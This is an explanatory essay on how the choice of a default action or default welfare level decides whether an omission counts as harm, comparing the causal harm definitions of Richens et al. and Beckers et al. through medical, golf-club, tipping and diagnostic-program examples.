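# Omissions, failed rescues and withheld benefits: how the choice of default decides whether an AI has done harm

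## Why a harm verdict needs a point of comparison

A formal definition of harm is a rule for deciding whether what someone did or failed to do harmed another person and, in some versions, by how much. In 2022, two groups of researchers published such definitions with automated systems in mind, such as programs that choose drug doses or steer cars. Both definitions compare what happened with a default, which is either something the agent would normally have done or a level of welfare the person would normally have had. The choice of default matters most for omissions, which are failures to take an available action, such as treating, warning or rescuing someone.

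A patient is dying of a disease that a single dose of a drug would cure. A passing stranger sees the patient and the drug but does nothing, and the patient dies. In a second version, the doctor on duty does nothing, although clinical guidelines require giving the drug, and the patient dies. Both cases are adapted from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), where the drug works only some of the time. The patient loses the same thing in each case, yet most people would probably say that the doctor harmed the patient and that the stranger merely failed to help. *Counterfactual harm* takes the same view, and adds that the stranger's failure may still be morally reprehensible. A harm verdict, meaning a judgment of whether and how much someone harmed someone else, is therefore narrower than a judgment of how well they behaved.

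### The counterfactual comparative account and the golf clubs

Outcomes alone do not show who harmed whom. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway and 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Either way, 80 live and 20 die. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas about 10 of the 20 people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Since the survival rates are the same, the preference is explained by what would have happened to the patients who died if they had not been treated.

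According to the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms someone exactly when they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts this in terms of possible worlds: the event harms the person if they are better off in the world most like ours in which it does not happen. The account concerns overall harm, so a painful injection that prevents something worse does not count. It doesn't mention duties, rights or intentions, so it applies to diseases and falling rocks as well as to people's actions. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, calls it a main contender in the literature.

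Klocksiem also counts omissions among the account's most serious difficulties. The standard example comes from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Ben Bradley, which Hanna quotes. Batman buys golf clubs, intending to give them to Robin, who would have been happy to have them. The Joker talks Batman into keeping the clubs for himself. Given Batman's earlier intention, it is fairly clear that Robin would have got the clubs if Batman had not decided to keep them. Robin would have been better off, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

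This is the omission problem, which *Doing Harm*, a reply to Klocksiem, calls the "failure to benefit problem". Failing to benefit someone here means leaving them less well off than one could have made them, without thereby harming them. According to De Villiers-Botha's summary in *Harm* (2018), Bradley thinks the counterfactual comparative account is the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. He would have moral theory replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. Other philosophers defend the account, some by accepting that Batman did harm Robin, if only a little.

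The patient's case shows why a definition of harm can neither treat omissions just like acts nor exclude them entirely. If the doctor had given the drug, the patient would have lived, and the same is true of the stranger. So if we apply the account to omissions as it stands, both of them harmed the patient. Ruling that omissions never harm would clear the stranger and Batman, but it would also clear the doctor. To match the ordinary verdicts, a definition has to separate the doctor from the stranger, even though they did the same thing with the same result.

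### Doing and allowing

The separation resembles the familiar distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Doing harm means bringing about a bad outcome, while allowing harm means not preventing a bad outcome that one could have prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith kills his young cousin by drowning him in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels held that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Many philosophers disagree, but one can draw the distinction without settling whether it has any moral weight.

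The distinction also differs from the one between moving and keeping still. As Philippa Foot pointed out, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow someone else to spoil it. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a potential benefactor telephones an attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. The benefactor has acted, yet seems only to have let the child die. Philosophers dispute both classifications. The distinction doesn't depend on intention either. A driver who runs someone over by accident has killed that person, while someone who watches a child drown in order to inherit a fortune has intentionally let the child die.

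Neither the doctor nor the stranger gave the patient the disease, so both seem to have allowed the death, and the distinction between doing and allowing does not separate them. Either an agent can harm someone by allowing something, or the doctor's duty has changed how we describe what the doctor did. There is some evidence that people's descriptions do shift in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Cushman and colleagues (2008) in which moral appraisal influenced whether people classed behaviour as doing or allowing, and a study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) with a similar finding for end-of-life decisions. These findings do not show whether people classify cases correctly. If the definition of "doing" already contained a moral judgment, it would be trivial to conclude that doing is worse.

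### A causal model with two variables

Writing the case down formally shows exactly what is missing. A causal model is a set of variables joined by equations that say how each depends on the others. The patient's case needs only two. Let A stand for the action, with A = 1 if the person at the bedside gives the drug and A = 0 if not. Let Y stand for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient lives and Y = 0 if the patient dies. Since the disease is fatal without the drug and the drug never fails, the equation is

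Y = A.

The decision of the doctor or the stranger, which is outside the model, fixes the value of A. In fact A = 0, so Y = 0. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set A to 1 regardless of that decision, leave the remaining equation unchanged and recompute, which gives Y = 1. The patient would have lived but for the missing dose, so this is called a but-for comparison.

The equation contains information that a table of results does not. A hospital's records may show how many treated and untreated patients survived, but nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug. What would have happened to a particular patient who died depends on how the drug and the disease work, which the equations describe. In larger models the equations also include chance factors, which Richens and colleagues use to calculate the 10 needless deaths in 100 under treatment 2.

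The golf clubs case can be modelled with the same two variables: A = 1 if Batman hands over the clubs, Y = 1 if Robin has them, and again Y = A. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) model it this way in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, as do Richens and colleagues, who rename the characters Alice and Bob. Not acting is one of the values A can take, so the formalism can treat an omission as a cause. Beckers and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it allows someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and then does not to be a cause of the plants' death. But the equations alone do not distinguish acting from refraining. If we swapped the labels, writing 1 for withholding the drug and 0 for giving it, and adjusted the equation to match, we would get all the same answers.

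To represent how good or bad outcomes are, the model also needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how well off the person is. Beckers and colleagues put the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The numbers usually reflect the preferences of the person affected, but Beckers and colleagues suggest that we may prefer the parent's valuation to the child's when deciding whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream. Richens and colleagues also let utility depend on the action taken and on the circumstances, since a patient may care how a doctor treats a disease as well as whether the treatment works. For the dying patient, we can simply assign utility 1 to living and 0 to dying, so the missing dose lowers the patient's utility by 1.

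The two tellings have the same equation (Y = A), the same values (A = 0 and Y = 0) and the same utilities. Any rule that takes only these as input must give the same verdict on the doctor as on the stranger, so a rule that tells them apart needs a further input. Beckers and colleagues draw the same lesson from the golf clubs and a waiter whose customer leaves no tip, two cases with identical structure that many people judge differently.

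### Two places for the default

One way to supply the point of comparison is to specify a default action, as Richens and colleagues do. They compare the person's actual welfare with what it would have been had the agent taken the default action, and count any shortfall as harm. For the stranger, the default action is not to treat. The stranger did not treat, so the actual and default outcomes are the same and the harm is zero. For the doctor, the default action is to give the drug, which would have left the patient at 1 instead of 0, so the harm is 1.

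Beckers and colleagues instead use a level of welfare they call the default utility. Under their definition, conduct harms a person only if it causes an outcome with utility below that level. If the default utility for the doctor's patient is 1, because a patient in a doctor's care can expect the standard cure, then death falls below the default and the doctor's omission harmed the patient. If the default is 0 for the stranger's patient, who had no claim on a cure from anyone, then death does not fall below it and the patient was not harmed. Similarly, nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so his default is his welfare without them.

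Default actions and default utilities give the same verdicts in these simple cases. But a default action belongs to an agent, so two agents at the same bedside can have different ones, whereas a default utility belongs to the person affected and applies to anyone whose conduct might have caused the outcome. It also sounds odd to say that the stranger's patient had death as a default, which suggests that a default utility is more than a description of the patient's prospects.

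Both groups regard the freedom to choose a default as a strength. For Richens and colleagues, the question "was this harmful?" is incomplete without a point of comparison, just like asking whether a drug is effective without saying whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug. That seems right, but a doctor can usually say which comparison would be useful, while the parties to a dispute over harm may each want the comparison that favours them. Neither paper offers a general method for choosing the default.

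### Why machines make the question pressing

People usually manage without a definition of harm because they share a rough sense of who owes what to whom. Beckers and colleagues argue that automated systems need a formal definition because they lack this informal understanding. The argument is stronger for a car's control software than for a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing about harm and can often produce the ordinary verdict on a case like Batman's. But an explicit definition lets other people inspect its default and object to it, which a plausible answer does not.

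Richens and colleagues start from the fact that standard learning algorithms maximise a score computed from the circumstances, the action and the result, such as how long patients survive. If only survival counts, treatments 1 and 2 score the same. A designer could fix this in that one hospital by penalising deaths after treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that for every score of this kind, the way actions lead to results can change so that maximising the score can produce needlessly harmful choices, even if the system is retrained in the new conditions. A choice is needlessly harmful if another action would have served the person at least as well on average while doing less harm. The proof holds for any default action, so it gives a reason to build a comparison with a default into the machine but doesn't help designers choose the default.

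Ordinary language does not supply the default either. Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law" of robotics forbids a robot to harm humanity or, "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Richens and colleagues ask whether the second half describes harming by inaction or failing to benefit, and the wording leaves this unclear. If the clause covers only harmful inaction, it adds little to the ban on harming, but if it covers every failure to benefit, the robot has an open-ended duty to rescue.

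Legislators face a similar gap. Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, and the Commission recorded that stakeholders wanted the word defined. Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute that could follow. A hospital uses a program to look for tumours in brain scans. The program is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one operable tumour, nobody recommends surgery, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree that a human reader would probably have caught the tumour and that the patient would probably have lived. The family compares the death with the patient's probable survival under a human reader. The hospital replies that using the program was the best policy available, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers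 and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the right default, and their definition leaves the two sides to resolve it.

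## Withheld treatment, judged against a default action

If a drug always works, changing the default action from doing nothing to giving the drug raises the harm of withholding it from 0 to 1. Most treatments cure some patients, do nothing for others and occasionally kill someone, so withholding one may deny the patient a cure, make no difference or prevent a death. Richens and colleagues therefore define harm as an expected value, which they calculate from a causal model of how patients respond.

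### The definition

When there are only a few possible outcomes, such as living and dying, the definition is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced. (For quantities that vary continuously, such as the severity of symptoms, an integral replaces the sum.) Here a is what the agent did and y is what happened. The context, x, covers facts that the action cannot influence, such as the patient's medical history. The default action is ā, and Y(ā) is the outcome that would have followed from it. U is the patient's utility function, and the probability P comes from the causal model.

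To apply the formula, we start by treating the actual outcome as evidence about the patient. If someone died without treatment, for example, we know that they were not going to recover on their own. We then replace the actual action with the default, leave the patient's constitution as it was, and work out how likely each outcome would have been. Finally, we compare utilities, using max{0, …} to keep only the possibilities in which the default would have left the patient better off. Possibilities in which it would have left them worse off don't reduce the harm. They count towards a separate quantity, benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

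All of this concerns a case whose outcome is known. Someone still deciding what to do can calculate an action's expected harm by averaging h over its possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its average utility minus the default's. The average utilities don't determine the expected benefit and expected harm separately, though. An action that is better than the default by 0.3 on average might have an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, or an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

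### Three actions and three defaults

The two treatments from the previous section differ in just this way. In the model that Richens and colleagues build for them, half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The three traits are independent of each other. Untreated patients live if they are robust. Patients who get treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, and patients who get treatment 2 live if they are not allergic, whether they are robust or not. So 50% survive untreated and 80% survive under either treatment. (For treatment 1, the deaths are the patients who are both resistant and not robust, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.)

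Three yes-or-no traits make eight types of patient. Merging the types that fare alike leaves six groups:

| Patients in every 100 | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 4 | die | die | die |

If living has utility 1 and dying has utility 0, the expected harm of an action is simply the share of patients who die under it but would have lived under the default. For example, if the default is treatment 1, withholding treatment harms the groups of 24 and 6, so its expected harm is 0.30. The same count for every combination gives this table:

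| Default action | Harm of withholding treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues themselves report only the figures for a default of no treatment. The other two rows are calculations from their model.

Withholding treatment is harmless if the default is no treatment, but with the same patients, drugs and survival rates, it is the most harmful of the three actions under either of the other defaults. The harm is greater when the default is Treatment 2 than when it is Treatment 1, even though both treatments have the same survival rate. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so the harm of withholding it is the gap between 80% and 50% survival. Treatment 2 would have saved 40 of the patients who die untreated, but it would also have killed 10 who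 recover on their own. Sparing those 10 counts as a separate benefit and does not reduce the harm.

The default also decides which treatment looks worse. If the default is no treatment, only treatment 2 does harm, which fits the preference for treatment 1 that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors. But if a hospital has made treatment 2 its standard and we use that as the default, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients in 100 whom only treatment 2 would have saved, and treatment 2 does no harm. Since the survival rates are equal, treatment 1 then meets the test for a needlessly harmful choice. In the example that motivated it, the definition therefore matches the doctors' preference only if the default is no treatment or treatment 1.

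Doing nothing is the usual comparison for judging a medicine, but it can be disputed. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss the same two treatments and argue that, when such effective treatments exist, the reasonable standard is that the patient is cured. By that standard, a death after treatment 1 can also count as harm.

A default can also be a policy that prescribes different drugs to different patients or involves chance. If half the doctors in a region would have given treatment 1 and half treatment 2, the default could be a random choice between the two. The expected harm of withholding treatment would then be 0.35, midway between 0.30 and 0.40.

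### What survival rates can establish

Working out the figures in the table requires knowing how the treatments work, but a clinical trial would reveal only the survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%. How much of the table could someone infer from those rates?

If no treatment is the default, treatment harms only the patients who would die with it and survive without it. Their share can't exceed the share who die when treated or the share who survive untreated, whichever is smaller. Richens and colleagues use this kind of upper bound when the causal model is unknown. Here 20% die when treated and 50% survive untreated, so the harm is between zero and 0.20. Both treatments have the same survival rate and therefore the same range, so the trial gives no reason to prefer treatment 1.

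The range narrows to a single figure if we assume that a patient's outcome under treatment gives no information about how the same patient would have fared without it, which Richens and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in clinical trials. On that assumption, half of the people who die after either treatment would have lived without it, and both treatments have an expected harm of 0.10. The assumption is right for treatment 2, because allergy and robustness are independent, but wrong for treatment 1, because robust patients never die after it.

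Withholding treatment is easier to assess. If 80% of patients survive with treatment and 50% without, then between 30 and 50 patients in 100 would die untreated but live with treatment, however the treatment works. So if the agreed default is to treat, survival rates prove that withholding treatment does harm on average, though not exactly how much. They don't prove that treating does any harm when the default is to do nothing. A doctor accused of withholding an effective treatment will therefore have a stronger defence in disputing the default than the statistics.

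### Two doctors and a bystander

Richens and colleagues use this model to work through a series of cases, including the doctor and the stranger from the previous section. In four of these cases a patient has died, and we can use the death as evidence when calculating the harm.

In the simplest case, the patient received treatment 1. Most people asked whether it harmed the patient would imagine the same patient with no treatment or a placebo, so that is the default. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 is resistant to it and not robust, and would also have died untreated, so the harm is 0.

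In the next case, clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives the patient nothing. Richens and colleagues take treatment 1 as the default and say only that the expected harm is greater than zero, but their model also gives the amount. Of every 100 untreated patients, 50 die, and treatment 1 would have saved 30 of those 50, so the expected harm to a patient who has died is 0.6. The figure in the table is lower, at 0.30, because it also covers the robust patients, who survive without treatment and so lose nothing by not getting it.

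If a bystander with no duty of care also gives the patient nothing, the default is not to treat, so the harm is 0. The difference from 0.6 comes entirely from the default. Richens and colleagues also change the default in the golf clubs case. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms Bob by 1.

In the remaining, harder case, a doctor follows guidelines that prescribe treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues compare the treatment with no treatment. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have recovered on their own, so the harm is 0.5. If the guidelines set the default, as they did for the doctor who withheld treatment 1, the harm would be 0. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this default is tempting, but they argue that someone who asks whether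 receiving the treatment harmed the patient wants to know the effect of the treatment itself, whatever the doctor was supposed to do.

Each of these verdicts is plausible, but no single rule for choosing the default produces them all. If we always used no treatment as the default, the doctor who ignored the guidelines would have done no harm. If we used the guidelines whenever they apply, the doctor whose patient died of the allergic reaction would have done no harm. Both doctors have a duty to follow guidelines, but Richens and colleagues choose different defaults for them because they phrase one question in terms of a doctor who "fails in their duty" and the other in terms of "receiving this treatment".

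This is a reasonable account of how people talk about harm. But when something depends on the verdict, each side can phrase the question to suit itself and get a correct answer under the definition. The family of the allergic patient can ask whether the drug did harm, while the hospital can ask whether the doctor left the patient worse off than following the guidelines would have.

Anyone who builds a harm calculation into a program must choose the default action in advance. For an AI assistant that manages a person's medical care, Richens and colleagues suggest standardised treatment rules as the default. This is practical because such rules often exist already and because withholding a standard treatment then counts as harm. But if the assistant follows the rules exactly, the calculation can never count any harm from the treatments they prescribe.

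### The missed tumour

The dispute over the missed tumour, which comes from Beckers and colleagues, also depends on the choice of default. The family takes a human reader as the default, and the hospital takes its own policy of using the program.

To apply the default-action definition, suppose that 100 patients have operable tumours, and that each patient lives if the tumour is found and dies otherwise. The program finds 90 tumours, and human readers would find 80. Human readers would have found 6 of the 10 that the program misses, and missed 16 of the 90 that it finds.

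If the default is a human reader, using the program has an expected harm of 0.06 and an expected benefit of 0.16. For a patient whose tumour the program missed, the harm is 0.6. If the default is the hospital's policy of using the program, the harm is 0. The family could also propose a stricter default, in which the reader, human or program, recommends surgery for every operable tumour. The harm is then 1, but it would also be 1 if a human reader had missed the tumour.

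The hospital's result of zero harm does not depend on its claim that the program is the best policy. If the program found only 40 of every 100 tumours, the harm would still be 0, because the hospital's action and the default would both be using the program. The program's accuracy can be a reason for choosing that default, but once we have chosen it, accuracy does not affect the calculation.

A harm of 0.6 to this patient does not show that the hospital should have used human readers, who would have saved 6 of the patients the program failed but lost 16 of those it saved. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the more general point that, when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by a counterfactual approach, which gives weight to harm of this sort, will usually let more people die than one chosen for its overall results. This is a good argument for the hospital's policy,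 but a much weaker one for saying that the program did not harm this patient.

Research on decision support also uses the family's comparison. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give an expert a set of possible answers to choose from, and it measures harm against the prediction the expert would have made alone. A system can then do harm only in cases that the expert would have got right without it. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. By the same standard, the invented tumour program would fail a limit of 0.05 and pass a limit of 0.10. Unlike a hospital that uses its own policy as the default, a hospital that sets such a limit acknowledges that some patients will be worse off because of the program, and has to say how many it will accept.

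### Whether performing the default can do harm

Beckers and colleagues object that on this definition an agent who performs the default action never does harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard, very reliable drug to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. In their view the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But prescribing the standard drug is the obvious default, so the definition gives a harm of 0.

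If the actual action and the default action are the same, the harm is zero. The same patient receives the same treatment in the same circumstances, so the outcome and its utility are the same. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in every causal model and for every utility function, as long as the default is a definite action in each context.

They deny that it is a problem, because they claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true. A drug's effect measured against the same drug is also zero, but that doesn't mean the drug has no effect. Calling an action the default also doesn't imply that it is right. If treatment 1 were unavailable, treatment 2 might well be the right choice, since it raises survival from 50% to 80%, but it would still have an expected harm of 0.10 compared with no treatment.

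The reply works for the case Beckers and colleagues describe. Suppose the illness is mild and leaves an untreated patient with a utility of 0.9, the drug restores the patient to 1, and 1 patient in 10,000 has a fatal reaction. If the default is no treatment, a patient who dies from the drug suffers a harm of 0.9. When the doctor prescribed the drug, the expected harm was only 0.00009, against an expected benefit of almost 0.1. So the doctor harmed the patient by writing a reasonable prescription, which is the verdict Beckers and colleagues want.

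But we had to abandon the obvious default to reach this verdict, and Beckers and colleagues ask what allows us to do that. They argue that the notion of a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one, and that Richens and colleagues give no systematic way to tell which actions qualify. They add that Richens and colleagues set out to say whether an action caused harm, but say only whether it caused harm relative to a chosen default.

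Richens and colleagues accept most of this description, since they consider a question about harm ambiguous until someone supplies a baseline. In their framework the user must provide a causal model, a utility function, a default and, if necessary, a list of the causal routes that count, just as researchers running a clinical trial have to choose a control. They also think the context of a question about harm usually implies the right comparison.

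The comparison with trials is a fair defence of the mathematics. In practice, though, researchers reporting a trial normally name the control group, so readers can see what an effect of zero means, whereas people who say that a doctor or a program "did no harm" usually don't name a default. Anyone who relies on this definition would have to publish the default along with the verdict.

The case of the standard drug is also fairly close to actual practice. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025), which criticises the counterfactual approach, compares a single treatment with no treatment, but when there are several it defines "doing no harm" against the existing standard of care. By that convention, a standard drug harms nobody, however many patients react badly to it, while a new drug harms everyone who would have done better on the old one. For treatments 1 and 2, the convention gives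 an expected harm of 0 for whichever the hospital adopted first and 0.16 for the other.

A definition could avoid choosing a default by calculating the harm under every possible default and taking the highest figure. Richens and colleagues mention this option and consider it undesirable in all the examples they explore. In their treatment model, the highest figures are 0.40 for withholding treatment and 0.16 for each of the two treatments. This method therefore misses the difference between treatments 1 and 2, which the definition was meant to capture. It also assigns the bystander the same harm as the doctor who ignored the guidelines.

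*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a fixed default. For any two actions of which one is better on average, a person is harmed if they do worse under the action that is better on average than they would have done under the other. Treatment 2 still has a harm of 0.10 when paired with no treatment. But withholding treatment is worse on average than either treatment, so pairing it with either one measures only the harm of treating. The definition therefore gives no figure for the harm of withholding treatment, whether by the doctor or the bystander.

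## Withheld benefits, judged against a default level of welfare

Unlike a default action, the default utility that Beckers and colleagues use leaves open how the person would have reached it. On their definition, an agent's conduct harms someone if it meets two conditions, which they label H1 and H2:

- H1: The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- H2: The agent's conduct, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

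Suppose the agent did x, the outcome was o, and the default utility is d. H1 requires that u(o) < d. H2 requires an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′). "Strict harm" also requires H3, which is that the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

"Caused" here covers every but-for cause, and also some causes that appear only when we hold certain facts at their actual values while changing the action. In most of this section's cases, a single action leads directly to a single outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed and the but-for comparison is enough.

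H2 closely follows a definition of harm that Bontly proposed in 2016. Beckers and colleagues add H1, which separates harm from failing to benefit.

### Why harm needs both conditions

Without H1, anyone who could have made another person better off but did not would have harmed them. The omission problem would then return, because Batman and every stranger who keeps their money would count as having done harm.

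It is less obvious why H2 needs the better alternative. Beckers and colleagues reject a simpler definition, on which harm is just causing an outcome below the default, because of diseases for which surgery can give only temporary relief. Suppose that health has a utility of 1, temporary relief 0.4 and death 0, and that the disease soon kills anyone who does not have the operation. They take being alive and healthy as the default for this patient, as for everyone, so d = 1. A surgeon who operates successfully causes an outcome of 0.4, which is below the default, so the simpler definition implies that the surgeon harmed the patient. That seems wrong. H2 gives the right answer, because the only alternative to operating would have led to 0.

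A surgeon who could have operated but did not would get the opposite verdict. The patient dies with a utility of 0, which is below the default, and operating would have led to a utility of 0.4. Both conditions hold, so withholding the operation harms the patient even though nobody could have restored them to health.

In the surgery case, the default is out of reach. Beckers and colleagues add a case in which it is within reach, taken from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg. Barney has a painful disease. Taking pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday would cure him completely, pill A alone would cure him partially, and nothing helps without pill A. Barney wrongly believes that pill A alone is the complete cure, so he takes it and skips pill B. If he had not taken pill A, he would have taken pill B. Suppose the default is a complete cure. Taking pill A caused a partial cure, which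 is below the default, but it did not harm Barney because he would have had no cure without it.

Beckers and colleagues don't discuss the pill that Barney skipped, but their definition covers it too. Given that he had taken pill A, taking pill B as well would have cured him completely, so skipping it meets both H1 and H2. This seems right, since skipping pill B was Barney's mistake. It also shows that, under this definition, an omission can be the harmful part of a course of conduct.

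### Golf clubs, a loyal caddy and an unpaid tip

In the golf clubs case, suppose Robin's utility is 0.6 with the clubs and 0.5 without them. Batman keeps the clubs, so Robin has 0.5 instead of the 0.6 he would have had if Batman had given them to him. Keeping the clubs rather than giving them therefore caused a worse outcome rather than a better one, so H2 holds.

Robin has no claim to the clubs, so the default is his utility without them, 0.5. His actual utility is no lower than that, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him.

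Beckers and colleagues then add some history to the example. Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years, and Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs at the start of every past season. This year he does not. The causal model, the utilities and the reasoning that establishes H2 are unchanged. But it now seems plausible that Robin's default is to receive clubs, which raises d to 0.6. Robin's actual utility is below 0.6, so H1 holds and Batman has harmed Robin.

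In their most realistic version, Batman thinks about tipping a waiter and decides to keep the money. In the United States a waiter's income depends substantially on tips, and this waiter almost always gets one, so the default is the utility of being tipped. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is the utility of not being tipped. With the same utilities as in the golf clubs case, the four verdicts look like this:

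| Case | Actual utility | Utility if Batman had given | Default utility | H1 | H2 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs, no expectation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Clubs, loyal caddy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tip, United States | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tip, Europe | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No | Yes | No |

Any default above 0.5, even 0.501, means that Batman harmed Robin. Someone who thinks that long service gave Robin only a weak claim to new clubs must still conclude that Batman harmed him, because the verdict can only be yes or no. This is one reason to want a measure of how much harm there was.

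### Disputes about the default

Beckers and colleagues welcome this flexibility, since many factors can affect the choice of default and reasonable people can disagree about it. The definition lets them say exactly what they disagree about.

Beckers and colleagues use euthanasia as their example. They treat the disagreement over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as a disagreement about the default. Suppose that a few more weeks of painful life would have a utility of 0.1 for the patient, and death a utility of 0. Ending the patient's life caused the worse outcome, so H2 holds. Someone who thinks the patient's default includes those weeks will set d at 0.1 and conclude that the doctor did harm, while someone who thinks the default for a patient in this condition is no better than death will set d at 0 and conclude that the doctor did no harm.

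But many defenders of euthanasia would say that the weeks of pain are worse for the patient than death. If they are right, and the doctor had no other option, no alternative would have been better for the patient, so H2 fails and the doctor did no harm whatever the default is. These defenders and their opponents disagree about the utility function, not the default. Beckers and colleagues say that anyone who ascribes harm has to justify both, so their definition can represent this dispute too. With the defenders' utilities, the default matters for a doctor who refuses to end the patient's life. Death would have been better than the pain, so the refusal meets H2, and whether it harmed the patient depends on whether the default is above the utility of those weeks.

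Richens and colleagues object to using any threshold. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the theft seems to harm the winner, even though the winner is still well off with the other half. If the default were the winner's ordinary wealth, H1 would fail and the thief would have done no harm. Beckers and colleagues can answer that defaults depend on context and that the winner's default rises to the full jackpot once the money has arrived. That gives the right verdict and suggests a workable rule for thefts, where the default is what the person already has. The rule doesn't help with withheld benefits, because neither the caddy nor the waiter has the benefit yet, so the default has to come from something other than their possessions.

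Beckers and colleagues' objection to default actions, that nobody has said systematically which ones are legitimate, therefore applies to default utilities as well. Richens and colleagues similarly say that it is easy to produce counterexamples to the rival definition by choosing the wrong default utility. Still, a default utility has an advantage when a standard drug causes a rare fatal reaction. To conclude that the doctor harmed the patient, Richens and colleagues have to set aside the obvious default action, prescribing the drug. Beckers and colleagues can keep the obvious default utility, that the patient is well or at least no worse than before. The doctor harmed the patient because death falls below that default and not prescribing would have been better.

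### How much harm

*Quantifying Harm* turns the two conditions into an amount. If doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}.

This measure sets the harm equal to the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the person's actual utility. The harm is 0 if that difference is negative or if the agent's conduct did not cause the outcome. When there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest amount any of them gives. It is positive exactly when H1 and H2 both hold.

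A restaurant bill shows why the formula uses the lower of the two utilities. Alice's meal costs $100. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so d = 0.2. Alice has only $5 with her, tips must be in cash and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves the $5, the waiter's utility is 0.05, which is below the default, but the harm is 0 because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the waiter is 0.19 short of the default, but the harm is only 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could have left only $4 more.

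Now suppose Alice has $30. The waiter would be best off if she left all of it, but any tip of $20 or more does no harm. If she leaves $5, the harm is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A $5 tip would do no harm if it were all she had, although the waiter would receive the same amount. In a country where nobody expects a tip, d = 0 and even leaving nothing does no harm.

*Quantifying Harm* notes that, once we know all the circumstances, we could set the default utility to whatever the default action would have produced. If we do, and a but-for comparison is enough to identify causes, the two groups' definitions give the same amount. The default action is one of the alternatives and leads to d, so the largest value of min(d, u(o′)) is d. The harm is then d − u(o), or 0 if that is negative, which is the shortfall that Richens and colleagues measure. The definitions can give different amounts when we choose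 d independently of any action, as we did for the patient whose surgery could give only temporary relief.

Such a choice can reverse the comparison between two treatments. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable at 0.5 without curing them, or operate, which usually restores the patient to 1 but occasionally kills. Let the risk of death be 2%. If the patient regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, the default is 1. Prescribing medication then withholds a cure from the 98% of patients for whom surgery would have worked, and its expected harm is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. The expected harm of operating is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, because medication would have kept the patients who die at 0.5. (*Quantifying Harm* gives the figures as 0.5 and 0.02, which puts the treatments in the same order.)

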